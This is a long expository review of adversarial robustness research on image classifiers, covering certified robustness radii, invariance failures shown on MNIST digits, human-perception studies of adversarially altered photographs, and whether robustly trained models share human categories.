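Muthukumar and colleagues show the same problem with an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip. They altered it in four ways, using noise, motion blur, a change in colour saturation, and a change in the direction of another class, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Only the last changed what the picture shows. They propose a distance that depends on direction and counts a change as large if it moves the image towards training images of other classes, but there is a limit to how good any distance can be.

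### A perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues give a short, two-part proof that building a fully aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

With an aligned distance d, one correctly labelled example aₖ of each class k is enough to classify every input correctly. A new input q gets the label of the closest example. If the true label of q is y, then a_y is the only example with the same label as q, so alignment gives d(q, a_y) < d(q, aₖ) for every other class k. For handwritten digits, ten labelled images and the distance would be enough to classify every possible digit without error.

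Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can use it to define an aligned distance. The distance between two inputs is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

Alignment is an extreme condition, though, because it requires every picture of a cat, in any pose and any light, to be closer to a given cat picture than any picture of a dog is. The lemma therefore rules out one possibility, that a simple formula such as a norm could define a ball containing every image with the same meaning and no others, unless the task is already easy.

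A misaligned distance can still provide a small valid ball, because the ball only needs a radius below ε*(x). The ball can also give useful coverage if the harmless changes of interest are small. In the grey image, sensor noise that moves each of the 1,024 pixels by at most one step on the 0–255 scale has an ℓ2 size of at most about 0.125. A ball of radius 0.5 covers all such noise and is still much too small to include the image with the speck erased.

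ε*(x) is hard to determine because it depends on true labels. Human judgments can only bound it from above. If people see an altered image as something new, ε*(x) is no larger than the change that produced it. Experiments on validity can therefore show that a radius is too large, but failing to find such an image does not confirm the radius, because a more skilful attempt might succeed.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

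The images came from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand large changes.

Their algorithm starts from a test image, say an 8, and searches the training images of other digits for one that can be made to resemble it. It may rotate each candidate by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, slant it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. It then keeps the closest match. The next step depends on the norm.

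For ℓ0, which counts changed pixels, the algorithm marks the pixels where the 8 and its match (a 3, for example) differ by more than one half. It groups them into regions and tries every combination of regions, because changing one region is often enough to turn the 8 into a 3. A generative network then scores how plausible each result is as a digit of the new class. This selection halves the number of changed pixels, to an average of about 26 out of 784 for the images that worked. For ℓ∞, the algorithm blends the original towards its match until the changes reach the limit of 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

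Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of raters agreed on a label different from the original. The raters were reliable, since they all agreed on the label for 98 of 100 unaltered images and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| Limit on the change | Method | Images that changed label for people |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (about 26 pixels on average) | algorithm | 55% |
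| ℓ∞, 0.3 | algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | algorithm | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. For ℓ0, the paper reports 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which add up to 107 even though there were only 100 images. The 2019 version gives 48, 34 and 18 in its text, but its table has 55% instead of 48%. For ℓ∞, its text gives 14 and its table gives 21%. The higher figures may count the most common answer without applying the 70% rule. The result for handmade images at 0.4, which matters most here, doesn't have this problem.

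That result means 44 of the 50 balls were invalid. With a sample of 50, the true share of invalid balls among test images could plausibly be from about 76% to 94%. It could also be higher, because the six failures may only reflect the limits of the person doing the editing. A change of 0.4 is enough to draw a new stroke in dark grey on the black background and to fade an existing white stroke to 0.6.

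### A certificate for the wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues had certified an MNIST model with CROWN-IBP, the bound-propagation method that the Shadow Attack also targeted. Its certified accuracy was 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran this model on all 100 images that their algorithm had made at that radius. The model gave 96% of them their original label, which is broadly consistent with the certificate. Its labels matched the human labels on 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade images, they matched on 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

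These two figures follow almost directly from the table above. People gave a new label to 37% of the algorithm's images and 88% of the handmade ones, which leaves 63% and 12% with their original label. Any model that kept the original label on every image would get the same scores, however good it was otherwise. The experiment showed that it was wrong to require a constant label at this radius. It found no bug in the certifier and no weakness specific to this network.

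A simple model from the 2019 study shows how a classifier can be so stable and still miss changes in meaning. It first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white, then passes the result to a neural network. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so this step reduces accuracy only slightly, and it makes the classifier immune to most changes of up to nearly 0.5. But if somebody adds a few dark grey strokes to turn a 1 into a 4, the first step deletes them, and the network receives the same image as it did for the 1.

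Tramèr and colleagues also compared models without certificates, using only images that people labeled differently after the change. On the ℓ∞ images with a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, or on about seven of roughly 21 images. A network adversarially trained at that radius never agreed with them. On the ℓ0 images, the undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, and the robust networks did so between 27% and 58% of the time.

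The comparison depends on which undefended network one picks. The one in the 2019 version reached 54% on the ℓ0 images, slightly below two of the robust models, and 0% on the ℓ∞ images. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* by using the same architecture throughout. They trained one network normally and then trained it further against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3. Its accuracy on handmade images from the 2020 study, measured against the human labels, fell from 80.0% to 57.9%.

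### Overly robust features

These models classify about 99% of ordinary test images correctly, even though a model that ignores meaningful changes should do badly on those images too. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small mathematical model of a dataset.

Each input has a hidden class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is x₁ = z/2, and the true label is the sign of x₁. The second feature, x₂, equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise. The other d features are each mostly noise, with a small shift of z/√d towards the correct class.

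In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless for predicting it. But people who build datasets tidy them, for example by leaving out odd cases and centring the objects. The model represents this by lowering k to just above 1. With k = 1.1, x₂ matches the class about 95% of the time.

A classifier that looks only at the sign of x₂ gives the same answer under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.99, because x₂ is always +1 or −1. Apart from a few labelling errors, its certified accuracy at radius 0.99 is about 95% on the tidy data, and testing it on data collected in the same way doesn't reveal a problem. However, any change larger than 0.5 can flip the sign of x₁, and with it the true label, while the classifier's answer stays the same. An attacker who can make changes of up to 0.99 can therefore make the classifier disagree with the oracle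 on every input.

The paper calls x₂ an overly robust feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the dataset and withstands changes that would alter the label itself. In its MNIST example, the feature is the number of pixels brighter than one half, which doesn't define an 8 but is a fairly good sign of one and hardly changes under ℓ∞ noise of 0.4.

The remaining d features produce the opposite failure. With d = 10,000, each leans towards the right class by only 0.01, but together they are informative, so a classifier trained only for accuracy uses them. An attacker can reverse all that evidence by shifting each of these features by 0.02, without changing x₁.

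The toy model shows that certified accuracy can fail to reflect meaning even when the proof is correct and the centres are correctly labelled. High certified accuracy at a large radius may even be a warning sign, because if the radius exceeds ε*(x) for most inputs, a model can achieve that accuracy only by relying on something other than what defines the label.

### Training against both failures

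In the toy model, randomly shuffling x₂ and the noise features during training would force the classifier to use x₁. In practice, developers can use data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training images that are known to keep their label. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST models against an adversary that first rotates and shifts a digit slightly and then adds ℓ∞ noise. Rotated and shifted digits of different classes are closer together than the originals, so a model that fits the data can no longer be constant over large balls. As expected, robustness at large radii became harder to reach, and the models' labels matched people's labels more often on the altered digits. Models trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended model.

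Rauter and colleagues tried a more direct remedy by including images with changed meanings in the training data. They generated 500 such images with the published algorithm and asked ten people to label them. The human labels were essential, because training a normal network on the algorithm's labels reduced its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Digits under attack, same meaning | Digits with changed meaning |
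|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, plus 500 images with changed meaning | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The combined training recovered 13 points on one kind of failure and lost 10 on the other. The last two columns are based on about 100 images each, so either difference could be off by several points. The network was trained with a fixed limit of 0.3 and some examples where that limit is wrong, but without a valid radius for each image, so the compromise is not surprising.

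### Is 0.4 a fair radius?

One objection is that few people would make the claim the experiment challenges. A limit of 0.4 lets every pixel change by up to 102 steps out of 255, almost thirteen times the 8 steps usual for CIFAR-10. At 0.5, any image can become a uniform grey, so 0.4 is near the point where the task stops making sense. MNIST is also unusual because its pixels are nearly all black or white.

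Tramèr and colleagues answered this by testing models trained at smaller radii, from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often a model agreed with people on the altered digits, and even models trained at radii below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended one. Training also made models invariant to larger changes than they were robust to. A model trained at 0.2 withstood ordinary attacks of size 0.3 on only 6% of images, but it was more prone than an undefended model to invariance failures at 0.3 and above.

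This is a good answer to a claim about training, but it does not answer the objection for certificates. The altered digits in these tests are at distances of 0.3 and 0.4. A certificate with a radius of 0.1 does not cover them, and the experiment did not test whether digits can change meaning within 0.1. The success rate of hand editing fell from 88% to 26% when the limit dropped from 0.4 to 0.3, which suggests that such digits would be rare. So training for robustness at a small radius may make a model less responsive to changes in meaning outside that radius, while the small ball itself remains valid.

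Researchers had published certified accuracy at 0.4 as an achievement, which weakens the charge of attacking a straw man. Tramèr and colleagues also note that many regarded robust classification on MNIST as close to solved. Even at 0.3, a common benchmark for this dataset, about a quarter of the balls tested by hand were invalid.

### Invariance failures in photographs

Later work found models that are insensitive to meaningful changes in photographs as well, though most of this work did not keep the changes small. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) start with a photograph of one class, such as a goose, and move it step by step towards a photograph of another, such as a terrier. From each step they remove the part that would lower the model's confidence in "goose". The final image looks like the terrier, but the model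 still classifies it as a goose with high confidence.

For an ordinary ResNet-50, this final image differs from the terrier photograph by only about two steps out of 255 in a typical colour value, so one could equally call it an adversarial example made from the terrier, as with the spheres. The blends between the starting photograph and two such final images are more telling. Across these blends, the ordinary network's confidence in the original class averaged 0.56. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 0.83, although it was less confident about the original photographs. In a transformer called DeiT-S, adversarial training lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59, so it doesn't increase invariance in every architecture.

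There is also evidence that robust training helps in some respects. Engstrom and colleagues found that images with different true labels but nearly identical scores are hard to construct for robust networks and easy to construct for ordinary ones. Tramèr and colleagues, who cite this work, reply that it concerns a network's scores under unlimited changes, not its final answer within a ball. In a test with 25 people, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (*Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, 2025) found that images stay more recognisable after changes that a robust network ignores than after changes that an ordinary network ignores. This advantage shrinks for changes to the network's deeper layers.

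In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) searched for large changes that leave a model's answer unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the attacked model still gave the original label with full confidence after ℓ2 changes of about 16, while a second network recognised only 48.5% of the changed images. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. The images turn into coloured noise rather than another class, so most would have "no label" and fall outside the definition of an invariance failure above. The changes are also about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5.

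Current models that answer questions about pictures often miss small changes that alter the correct answer. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed one essential part from an object in a photograph, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle, and asked whether that part was visible. In October 2026 it tested nine models on 452 such images. The models correctly answered that the part was missing in 40% to 70% of cases, compared with 98% for people, and no model was right on 73 of the images. On the original photographs, the models answered the same questions correctly at least 94% of the time. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) altered pictures so that the correct count changed, for example by giving an animal an extra leg. A small model, Qwen-3B, kept its old answer in 131 of the 138 cases it had first got right. Text models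 can also miss such changes. When *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) flipped one quantifier in programming tasks, only 54% of the solutions changed in response.

None of these photographic tests used a certified ball. They make it less plausible that a model's answer changes whenever the meaning does, but they do not show whether the usual balls around photographs are valid.

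### Balls of the usual size

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) sort ℓ∞ radii for CIFAR-10 by how the altered images look. They consider changes at 8/255 imperceptible. At 16/255, some images look unchanged and others partly resemble another class, and at 32/255 many have changed class altogether. They based these categories on their own inspection of examples, without a panel of raters.

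Their training results are consistent with this. Standard adversarial training gave 81.1% accuracy on unaltered images at 8/255 and 64.9% at 16/255. They attribute the drop to contradictory training signals, as when an altered frog looks partly like a deer but the training label is still "frog". The drop alone does not prove this explanation, because larger changes make the task harder even when the correct label stays the same. Their remedy trains as usual up to 12/255, then alternates between two kinds of altered images. The model must keep its answer on images that a learned similarity measure keeps close to the original, but its answer may move part of the way to the new class on more strongly altered ones.

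For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that an ℓ∞ change of 16/255, four times the usual radius of 4/255, can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. Cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes. Replacing the goldfinch with the pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19, while the usual radius is 3.0 for attacks and 1.0 for the proofs in the table of results. These examples show that the norms don't match human judgment, but not that the usual radii are too large to preserve meaning.

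Small objects are the exception. Erasing a square object n pixels wide that differs from its background by 0.25 in all three colours changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 × n × √3. With a radius of 3.0, n can be as large as 6, and with a radius of 1.0 it can be 2. ImageNet classes usually refer to things that fill much of the picture, so losing such a small patch seldom matters. In a medical scan or a photograph of a distant road sign, the patch may be the entire object to be classified, and the same radius would then certify a model that gives the same answer whether or not the object is there.

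## What human observers see

Experiments with people are needed to test whether the usual balls are valid. In some experiments participants say whether an image looks altered, and in others they say what it shows. The first answer doesn't determine the second. A goose photograph covered in faint speckle looks altered but still shows a goose. Someone who has never seen the original may look at an altered picture of a horse, see a dog and suspect nothing. A ball becomes invalid only when the alteration changes what people see the image as showing, whether or not they notice that it was altered.

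### Noticing a change

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether people notice adversarial changes to images. They recruited 330 people online and showed each person ten bird photographs in five versions: the original, and copies attacked with ℓ∞ limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Participants said whether they thought each picture was altered. They almost always missed the smallest changes, but a majority noticed at 4/255, and more than 80% did at 8/255. The design made noticing fairly easy, since participants saw sample alterations beforehand and could compare versions of the same bird.

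Other pictures and attacks give different thresholds. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw altered faces beside the originals and did no better than chance at 4/255. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people rated how much altered photographs differed from the originals, from 1 (no visible difference) to 3 (an annoying difference). The average rating was below 2 for changes of up to 8/255 and above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255. Participants in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) knew that some images were altered, but they flagged only 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

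The 2026 paper also compared four attacks at the same ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. People picked images from one attack as altered 84% of the time and images from two others only about 30% of the time. These rates only show how visible the attacks were relative to each other, because each participant had to pick 20 of 40 images as altered when all 40 were, which fixed the average at 50%. But that is enough to show that the ℓ∞ size of a change doesn't determine how visible it is.

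Some security arguments assume that a human operator looks at every input, so a certificate mainly has to cover the changes that the operator would miss. Redgrave and Czajka conclude for this reason that robustness to very small changes deserves more attention. None of these experiments tested validity, because nobody asked the participants which bird or whose face they were looking at.

### New labels at the usual CIFAR-10 radius

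Researchers have commonly assumed that an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image is safe. Addepalli and colleagues, for example, treated changes of that size as imperceptible and inferred that the true label stays the same. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their projection, mentioned earlier, is that accuracy under attack levels off near 90% however much computation goes into training, and they wanted to know whether something about the task itself explained that ceiling.

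Their best model kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each of these images, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They then did the same for the unaltered version. The language model GPT-4 was a fourth rater for the attacked images.

The three people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images on average. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, and each person's fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 got 44% of the attacked images right. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or one person did so with high confidence. Under that rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. Most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model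 for about 280 (39%) of the invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because they clearly show something of another class. The remaining invalid images are ambiguous and show nothing recognisable.

To estimate how people would do on the whole benchmark, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that they would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images, invalid ones removed |
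|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Estimated human accuracy is close to the projected ceiling for models, which suggests that invalid images explain much of that ceiling. They explain less of the model's current shortfall, since people fall 9.5 points short of perfect accuracy and the model falls 26.3 points short. Most of the model's errors under attack are therefore errors by human standards.

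The relevant figure for the validity of the balls is 727 out of 10,000, or about 7%. This may be too low because nobody labelled the other 7,371 attacked images. The AutoAttack search was also for images that fool a network, and a search for images that mislead people might find them in many more balls. The rule is also lenient, since one confident person is enough to make an image valid.

The figure may also be too high. The raters made mistakes on the unaltered images too. Their reported drop in accuracy implies that they mislabelled between 11% and 15% of those, so perhaps a third or more of their errors on the attacked images had nothing to do with the attack. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the sample over-represents hard ones. The model gets 6.3% of test images wrong without any attack, so about 630 of the 2,629 were ordinary mistakes. Some of the 727 were probably difficult to label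 from the start. The deceptive images, which make up just under 3% of the test set, are better evidence of a changed label. The main limitation is that only three people rated the images, all from the team that ran the study.

Even the lower figure refutes the assumption that every ball of radius 8/255 is valid, though it is far below the 88% that Tramèr and colleagues reached by hand-editing digits at a radius of 0.4. If a model labels the original correctly, a certificate for a ball that contains a deceptive image proves that the model mislabels that image, as with the speck.

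The finding matters less for the ℓ2 certificates in the table of results, whose CIFAR-10 radii are 0.42 and 0.5. An attack that changes every colour value by the full 8/255 it is allowed moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, so most of the invalid images probably lie well outside the certified radii.

### Steering what people see

ImageNet photographs are much larger, and the main study of them allowed larger changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, estimated that random noise with an ℓ2 size of up to 30 doesn't stop people from recognising what a photograph shows. That is small compared with the typical difference between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130, but if spread evenly it would shift every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. They asked whether a well-chosen change of the same size could stop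 people from recognising what the photograph shows.

Gaziv and colleagues searched for small changes to photographs that would alter the category people see in them. They used four versions of the network ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. They altered each photograph by projected gradient descent to shift the network's classification either away from the photograph's own category or towards a particular other one. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab, with no time limit. The researchers also included trials with plain circles and triangles to estimate how often each person clicked at random, and corrected the results for it.

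When the changes came from the network trained at a limit of 3, people no longer named the original category in about 90% of answers at size 30. When the search aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Changes from the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. Blending a photograph with one from the target category, also up to size 30, did not make people choose that category. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

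Targeted changes also worked when the starting images were not ImageNet-like. They succeeded 55% of the time on photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time on pure noise.

The contrast between the two kinds of network helps explain why researchers long thought people were immune to such changes. The ball around a photograph contains the same images whichever network is attacked, but the network determines which of them the search finds. Attacks on ordinary networks mostly find images that people see as the original plus some noise. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) influenced people with images made from ordinary networks, but only people who had very little time to look. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018) reported an early version of the later result. Crowd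 workers gave images their original labels when the attack targeted an undefended network, but gave them new labels when it targeted a network with the paper's defence and pushed that network towards a confident wrong answer.

An experiment on validity can find no effect on people because the network used to choose the image changes was a poor guide to human vision. Gaziv and colleagues call their rates lower bounds for this reason. People needed changes about twice as large as the network did for the same level of disruption, so a network closer to human vision might find smaller changes that disrupt people's perception as much.

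Changes of size 30 lie far outside the usual ImageNet balls, which have ℓ2 radii of 3.0 for attacks and 1.0 for proofs. Gaziv and colleagues also calculated how large the targeted changes must be to begin working. With the best network, the size had to reach about 9 before people chose the target more than 10% of the time. That is three times the larger radius, and it also exceeds 6.1, the greatest ℓ2 distance that an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows. The study therefore gives no evidence that the usual ImageNet balls are invalid for telling dogs from birds. However, ImageNet's 1,000 classes are much finer and include dozens of dog breeds. Participants did not have to tell breeds apart, and the change that turns one breed into another may well be smaller.

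A change of size 9 spread evenly over an ImageNet image shifts each colour value by about six steps, not far from the eight steps at which some CIFAR-10 images changed their label. ImageNet balls may therefore look safer mainly because researchers chose a smaller limit for them. The comparison is rough because the image sizes and tasks differ.

### Leaning towards another class

People's judgements can also shift towards another class even when they don't see that class in the image. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two altered copies of one photograph, of an omelette for example, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. An attack had altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. Participants could look for as long as they liked.

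With changes of two steps out of 255, people picked the copy altered towards the target class 52% of the time. The effect is small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. A network that was not used to make the images made the corresponding choice 85.3% of the time. When people had to name what a single picture showed, however, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. These changes therefore leave the label unchanged, and balls that contain them can still be valid. But people's choices between the copies are evidence that small adversarial changes are not meaningless noise to them.

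How experimenters frame the choice can strongly affect results like these. Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can anticipate the labels machines give to adversarial images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that much of the agreement came from educated guesses. If an image has the right colour for one of the options, people pick that option without seeing the object. When Dujmović and colleagues controlled for the choice of images and options, they found agreement close to chance.

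The objection is weaker against Gaziv and colleagues, who offered the same nine categories every time and used images from ordinary networks of the same size as a control. But their participants could not answer "none of these", so some of the 60% who reported the target category may have seen only a hint of it.

### Using people to choose a radius

One could set a radius by showing people altered images and stopping where they begin to disagree with the original label. In an early attempt, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) presented attacked MNIST digits to 349 people. They classified about 90% of the images correctly when the attack had changed no more than 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784), and 71% when it had changed more. A developer could easily mistake this result for a safe limit of 112 pixels.

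Tramèr and colleagues later gave about half of their digits a new label by changing roughly 26 pixels in each. This worked because they chose the pixels to change what people see, whereas the 2015 attack chose them to fool a network. The 2015 experiment showed that typical attacked images stay readable with up to 112 altered pixels, but validity depends on the worst possible image within the limit. Human tests of a radius should therefore use images designed to mislead people, either by hand or with a robust network as a guide.

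Raters also need to see the unaltered images. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), crowd workers accepted the network's answer for 22% of attacked ImageNet photographs. ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, and the paper explains that people can often find the predicted object in the picture. In many cases it was probably there before the attack, so the result doesn't show that the attack changed what the photographs depict. Without ratings of the originals, an experimenter can't separate ambiguity the attack created from ambiguity already in the photograph.

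A single radius will suit some images better than others. Addepalli and colleagues found that an image's contrast is related to whether an attack within a given radius can change its true label, and they took contrast into account when evaluating models at large radii. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing individual images from the benchmark if AutoAttack can make them invalid.

Removing the invalid images makes the benchmark fairer, but it does not show that the remaining balls are valid. Raters saw only one altered image from each ball, and AutoAttack would have produced a different one against a different model. For certificates, the list of invalid images is most useful for identifying invalid balls. Once people have found an image in a ball that shows something other than the original object, a certificate for the whole ball no longer counts in any model's favor. The same problem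 can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an example in which the weaker attack used in adversarial training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, while the training label remained "horse".

### Do robust models share human categories?

The success of robust networks as guides suggests a more ambitious argument, that one could trust a model somewhat even outside its certified balls if robust training gave it the same categories as people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether it does, using images built to make robust models disagree.

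The experiment used four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained at 4/255: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each image, two of the models were assigned different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the input of an image generator until one model classified the image as a lion with high confidence and the other classified it as a race car with high confidence. The generator had been trained on real photographs, which kept the results from turning into noise. Six pairs of models, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images per combination gave 1,008 images.

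Sixty people then judged 168 images each, so every image received ten judgments. They saw the two class names, chose one, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They largely agreed, and a person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine raters about 86% of the time.

| Whose answers were compared with people's | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The four source models | those made to split that model from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
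| The four source models | those made with two of the other models | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust models | all 1,008 | 67.3% on average (60.7% to 73.2%) |
| Another participant | all 1,008 | 81.3% |

The four scores in the first row would average 50% however participants answered, so their average doesn't show that people were guessing. On every image, the two source models gave opposite answers and participants had to pick one, so each human answer agreed with exactly one model. If 70% of the answers for some pair had matched the first model, 30% would have matched the second, and the mean would still have been 50%. Each model took part in three of the six pairs, so the mean over all four must also be 50%. The reported scores of 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6% do average 50.0%.

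The individual scores could still vary. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose preferences followed one of the models, with a realistic amount of inconsistency. That model agreed with the simulated participants 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on its own images, which necessarily lowered the other models' scores. No model came anywhere near this with real participants, so none of the four is much closer to people than the others.

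The paper also reports scores near 50% for the images on which all ten raters agreed, and for answers that people called certain. The same arithmetic applies to these subsets, so they add little evidence about the models' overall agreement with people. But they do show that the disagreements are real, because when all ten people see a lion and one model confidently answers "race car", that model is wrong by any ordinary standard. The search can find such errors for every pair of models, but it targets them, so the 50% doesn't measure how common they are.

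The 17 other models provide better evidence. They are highly ranked classifiers from RobustBench, and Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or select any image, so the design did not tie their scores to 50%. None agreed with people as often as people agree with one another. The average gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The models' agreement with people exceeded the 50% expected by chance by a little over half as much as another person's would. The models agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share an alternative set of categories either.

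The images came from a search for disagreement between robust models, and the 17 models had similar training, so the images probably over-represent cases that are hard for such models. The 67.3% is therefore not an estimate of agreement on everyday photographs. Nobody searched for images on which particular people disagree, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have similar blind spots that are difficult to find. The images also lie outside the balls in which the models had learned to be stable, so the result is not evidence against their robustness within those balls.

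### Does robust training help at all?

Reznik and colleagues tested only robust models, so their scores can't show whether robust training made the models more or less like people. An earlier study they cite, by Golan and colleagues, compared ordinary and adversarially trained models on small images. When the two kinds of model disagreed, people tended to side with the adversarially trained one.

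Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that adversarial training also made the embeddings of two widely used image models, CLIP and DINO, better at predicting which pictures people find similar. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied metamers, which are artificial inputs that produce the same response inside a model as a natural input. Metamers from the late stages of ordinary networks were typically unrecognisable to people. They were usually unrecognisable to other networks too, so each network had learned to ignore its own set of differences between inputs. Metamers from robust models are easier for people to recognise.

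Comparisons with monkeys' brains are less encouraging. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) used recordings from two macaques looking at pictures of objects. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, they calculated how strongly the activity for each image favoured one category over the other. They did the same for the networks and correlated the results image by image. The two monkeys correlated with each other at 0.57. Ordinary networks correlated with the monkeys at 0.29 on average, and nine adversarially trained ones at 0.27. Robust networks correlated with each other at 0.69, so adversarial training had made the networks more alike but no more like the monkeys. With 100 neurons from each of two animals, the study is too small to be conclusive, but it gives a reason not to treat agreement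 among robust models as a sign that they are right.

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested whether the accuracy of 118 models under AutoAttack was related to their scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that mostly compare models with human behaviour or with recordings from primate brains. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the differences in robustness between models. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and only for the weakest attack. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness under stronger attacks.

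Robustness had a strong positive correlation with scores on a few benchmarks. Some of these use pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and give high scores to models that go by shape. The more robust models therefore relied more on shape, as people do, although the paper's conclusion incorrectly describes these benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture.

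These results are all correlations across existing models, which differ in many ways besides robustness. Hoak and colleagues also used weak attacks, with a maximum of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet limit, so that the less robust models would not all score zero. Their result therefore provides little evidence about differences among the models at the top of RobustBench. Among those models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between accuracy under attack and agreement with people, although 17 models are too few to rule out a modest one.

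Reznik and colleagues explain the mixed record by noting that adversarial training requires a stable answer only within a small ball around each training photograph. To meet this requirement, a model must give up some fragile cues that people don't use, which may be why its mistakes look more sensible to people. But the training does not directly specify where the category "lion" should end outside those balls, and two models can meet the requirement equally well while placing that boundary differently.

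## Large changes that leave the meaning intact

Even when a ball is valid, most of the harmless changes that occur in use may lie outside it, as the one-pixel shift in the grey image did. A photograph changes much more when the camera tilts, the light turns warmer or a branch hangs in front of the object. A certificate does not cover such changes, so researchers have tested models on them directly, mostly by searching for errors.

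### Semantic adversarial examples

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, gave these errors their name. Suppose a classifier f is right about an image x. An altered image x* is a semantic adversarial example if

O(x*) = O(x) and f(x*) ≠ O(x),

where O is the human judge. This is the definition of a sensitivity failure without the limit ε on the size of the change.

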